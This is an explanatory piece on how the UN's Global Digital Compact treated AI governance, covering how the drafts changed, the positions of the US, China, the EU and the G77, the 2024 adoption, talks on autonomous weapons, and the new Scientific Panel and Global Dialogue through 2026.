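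Others wanted the UN to do less. The body's instructions already reflected this view, requiring it to avoid duplicating other forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Pakistan's ambassador had also raised concerns about duplication on behalf of the Group of 77 in 2022. A lot of work already existed by early 2024, when 44 UN entities had reported 50 documents on AI governance, in addition to the work of the OECD and the G7, a group of rich democracies. The body's members replied that no UN agency covered AI as a whole and that the groups outside the UN excluded most of the world.

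That is a good reason to give the other 118 countries a place to meet. It is a weaker reason to expect the meetings to change how companies build AI, because the leading developers are based in a few countries that already had other forums. Two of the members, Bremmer and Schaake (2024), were more hopeful. They wrote a month after the summit that the Compact proved there was "still hope for multilateralism" in a divided world.

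## What did governments agree in 2024, and what has followed?

Governments agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and to look for ways to pay for AI training and computing in poorer countries. They did not agree to regulate AI. These commitments are in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Both bodies had started work by July 2026, despite opposition from the United States.

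### From "govern" to "enhance"

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, led the talks on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* and wrote its drafts. In the zero draft of 1 April 2024, the last of five objectives was to "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". Six weeks later, revision 1 changed the objective to "strengthen international governance" of these technologies, though its chapter heading used the weaker verb "enhance". Revision 2 used "enhance" in the list of objectives too. Revision 3 dropped "emerging technologies", and governments adopted the resulting title: "Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity".

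A promise to govern AI requires a state to make and apply rules, while a promise to enhance governance can be met by attending a useful conference. The shorter title also left out other new technologies, but it made AI the sole subject of one of the Compact's five objectives. In 2021, Guterres had not even planned a separate track on AI for the summit.

The report's word "regulation" does not appear in the AI chapter of any of these drafts, or in the adopted chapter. The zero draft came closest in its human rights section, which said states would apply human rights law in the "use and regulation" of digital and emerging technologies. Revision 1 replaced that wording with "throughout the life cycle". The two ambassadors had already chosen "governance", a broader word that covers research, voluntary standards and meetings as well as law, so governments did not negotiate AI regulation out of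 the text between drafts.

The substance changed more than the title:

| | Zero draft, 1 April | Revision 1, 15 May | Revision 2, 26 June | Revision 3, 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months and early warnings | Reports at no set interval | Annual reports | "Assessments" at no set interval |
| Meeting on AI governance | Annual dialogue of experts, including AI safety institutes | Annual contact group of government experts | Annual dialogue of member states | Dialogue of governments and others at no set interval |
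| Global fund for AI | $100 million at launch in 2025 | $100 million at launch in 2025 | A fund of no stated size | "Innovative financing options" |
| The UN's role | "central" | "vital" | "critical" | "important" |

The table omits the most important cut. Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) would still have had states support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) reduced this to sharing best practices and promoting common understanding. Safety standards were the closest the drafts came to the regulation that Guterres had suggested.

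The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reported complaints that the text became vaguer with each revision to secure consensus. This is mostly true of the AI provisions, but Revision 2 added a promise to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems, and that promise remained in the final text.

### What each side wanted

The United States objected to the new bodies within the first month of talks. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, described a confidential paper in which the United States called any proposals for new panels, funds or mechanisms "premature". It wanted existing agencies to do more. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI and food security. It also doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions. In June the goal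 of "scientific consensus" became "scientific understanding", as Digital Watch noted in *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024). The drafts do not record who asked for the change, but it is consistent with the American objection.

Lynch reported that China wanted the UN to be "the main channel for AI governance", in a process that states would control. The Group of 77 had taken a similar position in February, asking for full and equal participation by all countries, a leading role for the UN and the transfer of technology on favourable terms. In a statement on the zero draft, it also welcomed the text's "measurable commitments and concrete deliverables". The fund was one of the few items in the AI chapter with a number, which had been removed by the end of June.

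The European Union shared some of the American doubts. Its ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, said on 1 July that he still did not understand what an AI fund would add, and that it would divert scarce money from existing programmes. He was willing to discuss the panel, but the EU would not support centralized structures that sidelined companies, experts and civil society. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, also warned against new bodies that duplicated existing work.

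These positions explain the result fairly well. The panel and the dialogue cost little and bind nobody, so governments with doubts could accept them. The fund needed contributions from the rich countries that thought it unnecessary.

Some civil society groups worried that the drafts pre-empted the AI Advisory Body, whose final report was not due until the end of August. The timing does look odd, since states were negotiating over a panel and a fund months before the experts had finished advising on them. But according to Lynch, the body had briefed member states on 25 March, a week before the zero draft, and had already suggested a panel reporting every six months, an annual contact group and a fund with $10 billion in start-up money. The two ambassadors seem to have borrowed from this unfinished work, but cut the fund by 99%. The groups' worry is better founded as a complaint that states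 settled most of the text before they could read the reasons for it.

### Two broken silences and a vote

On 12 July the ambassadors sent revision 3 to all states under a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. The EU, the United States, Russia and the Group of 77 all objected, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) by DENIC, which manages Germany's internet addresses. Western governments disliked the new institutions and processes in the chapters on AI, data and follow-up. The blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) called using the procedure diplomatically unwise.

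Outside groups had less chance to object. Organizations that had followed the talks from the start pointed out in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that revision 3, unlike earlier versions, was still not public three days after the deadline.

A fourth revision at the end of August, only slightly different from the third, also failed, but AI was no longer the main obstacle. This time the objections came from Russia and some members of the Group of 77, including India, Iran and Eritrea. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reported that their main criticisms concerned human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns.

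The outcome was still uncertain when the Summit of the Future opened on 22 September. Guterres had brought three speeches, one each for approval, rejection and an unclear result, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. Russia proposed amending the Pact to state that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction and should avoid duplicating work. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment.

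States approved the Congolese motion by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against it. The vote was on whether to consider the amendment, so it does not measure support for the Pact. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote.

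Russia distanced itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact, TASS reported. The next day its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said Russia had no obligations under provisions that lacked consensus (Africanews, *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future*, 2024). Russia's position made little legal difference because the documents do not bind any state.

Earlier in 2024, the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one drafted by the United States and the other by China. Guterres was therefore a little generous when he called the Compact "the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of artificial intelligence", as ABC News reported. The Compact added a promise to set up new UN mechanisms on AI.

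### What the Compact commits states to

Under the Compact, states will establish the Scientific Panel within the United Nations, with balanced regional representation, to assess the effects, risks and opportunities of AI. They will also start the Global Dialogue, for governments and "all relevant stakeholders", alongside existing UN meetings. They left the size, membership and timetable of both to later negotiations.

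States encouraged partnerships to train people and widen access to open AI models, data and computing power. They looked mainly to companies and philanthropists for funding, and invited Guterres to propose voluntary financing options. A high-level meeting will review the whole Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

The AI Advisory Body published its final report three days before the adoption, too late to change the text. Governments adopted two of its seven recommendations, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, but without the yearly reports or twice-yearly meetings the body wanted. They weakened three others. The standards exchange became a request that standards organizations work together, the capacity development network became general encouragement, and the global fund became a set of options for the Assembly to consider.

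The advisory body had proposed a framework for AI training data, but states instead asked a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group on data governance in general. The body had also proposed an AI office. States asked instead for a proposal to turn the office of Guterres's technology envoy into an office with a wider digital remit. That office now exists as the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

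Guterres has kept asking for the fund. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he set a target of $3 billion, thirty times the amount in the zero draft. The Compact does not oblige any government to pay into the fund.

### Autonomous weapons

The proposal to limit lethal autonomous weapons systems was pursued separately. Guterres made it much more specific in July 2023, when he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 in his policy brief on the new agenda for peace. The treaty would ban systems that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest.

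In the Pact, states agreed only to "advance with urgency" the discussions already under way, "with the aim to develop an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, and the Pact sets no deadline for it. According to ABC News, Guterres told the summit that the Pact committed states to steps "to govern the use of lethal autonomous weapons", which is a stronger commitment than the Pact's wording supports.

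A group of government experts holds the discussions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so a single military power can block a decision. DENIC reported that the group made no progress at its August 2024 session, though ten states, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, presented a draft that would apply existing humanitarian law to the weapons.

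The experts' task was to agree on the elements of an instrument and report to a review conference of the convention, scheduled for November 2026. Even if they fully succeeded, states would still have to negotiate the treaty itself, so the target of finishing one by the end of 2026 was out of reach well before the year ended.

### The two bodies since 2025

Negotiations on the details of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue lasted from January to August 2025. In June, diplomats clarified in the draft resolution that it covers only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Neither new body may therefore deal with military use, which was among the chief concerns of the experts the UN surveyed in 2024.

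Global Partners Digital, a British organization that works on human rights and technology, expressed serious doubts that month about whether the two bodies would be transparent, effective and based on human rights (*Final Stretch, High Stakes*, 2025).

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. Under its terms:

- The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Guterres proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them.
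- No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.
- The panel publishes a yearly summary of existing research. It should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe any.
- The Global Dialogue meets once a year, first in Geneva and then in New York. Its co-chairs sum up the discussion.

These terms restored some of what the drafters had removed in 2024, including a regular report and an annual meeting. They are still weaker than the zero draft, in which the panel would have reported twice as often and given early warning of dangers.

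The Biden administration joined the consensus on the Compact despite thinking new bodies premature, but the Trump administration has openly opposed them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia voted in favour, although it had disowned the Compact that created the panel. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

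The United States cannot stop the panel from working, since the members assess published research and do not need US permission. But it could make their work harder, because much of the most useful evidence about advanced AI belongs to American companies, which have no duty to share it with the UN.

The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, five months after its appointment, and the first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva the same month. According to a Group of 77 statement at the meeting, El Salvador and Estonia chaired the dialogue, and UNESCO and ITU ran its secretariat. Both agencies had resisted a bigger role for Guterres's technology envoy in 2024.

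### Talk and rules

The obvious criticism is that governments have chosen discussion over rules. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, and the dialogue cannot adopt any. There is also a risk that governments will point to the annual meeting when asked what they are doing about AI. The drafting history supports the criticism, because states removed the words that might have led to rules, such as "safety standards".

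Supporters reply that a universal forum is worth having even without powers. A regulator in a small country can learn from others there, and shared evidence may make later rules easier to agree on. Most members of the Group of 77 had no seat in the main AI initiatives outside the UN. At the dialogue's launch in September 2025, the group stressed that the benefits of AI were still very uneven, and in January 2026 it described the dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons.

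The dialogue could lead to a negotiated text, which would weaken the critics' case. The fourth revision of the 2025 resolution linked the two bodies to the Compact's review and provided for negotiations between governments, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, before that review.
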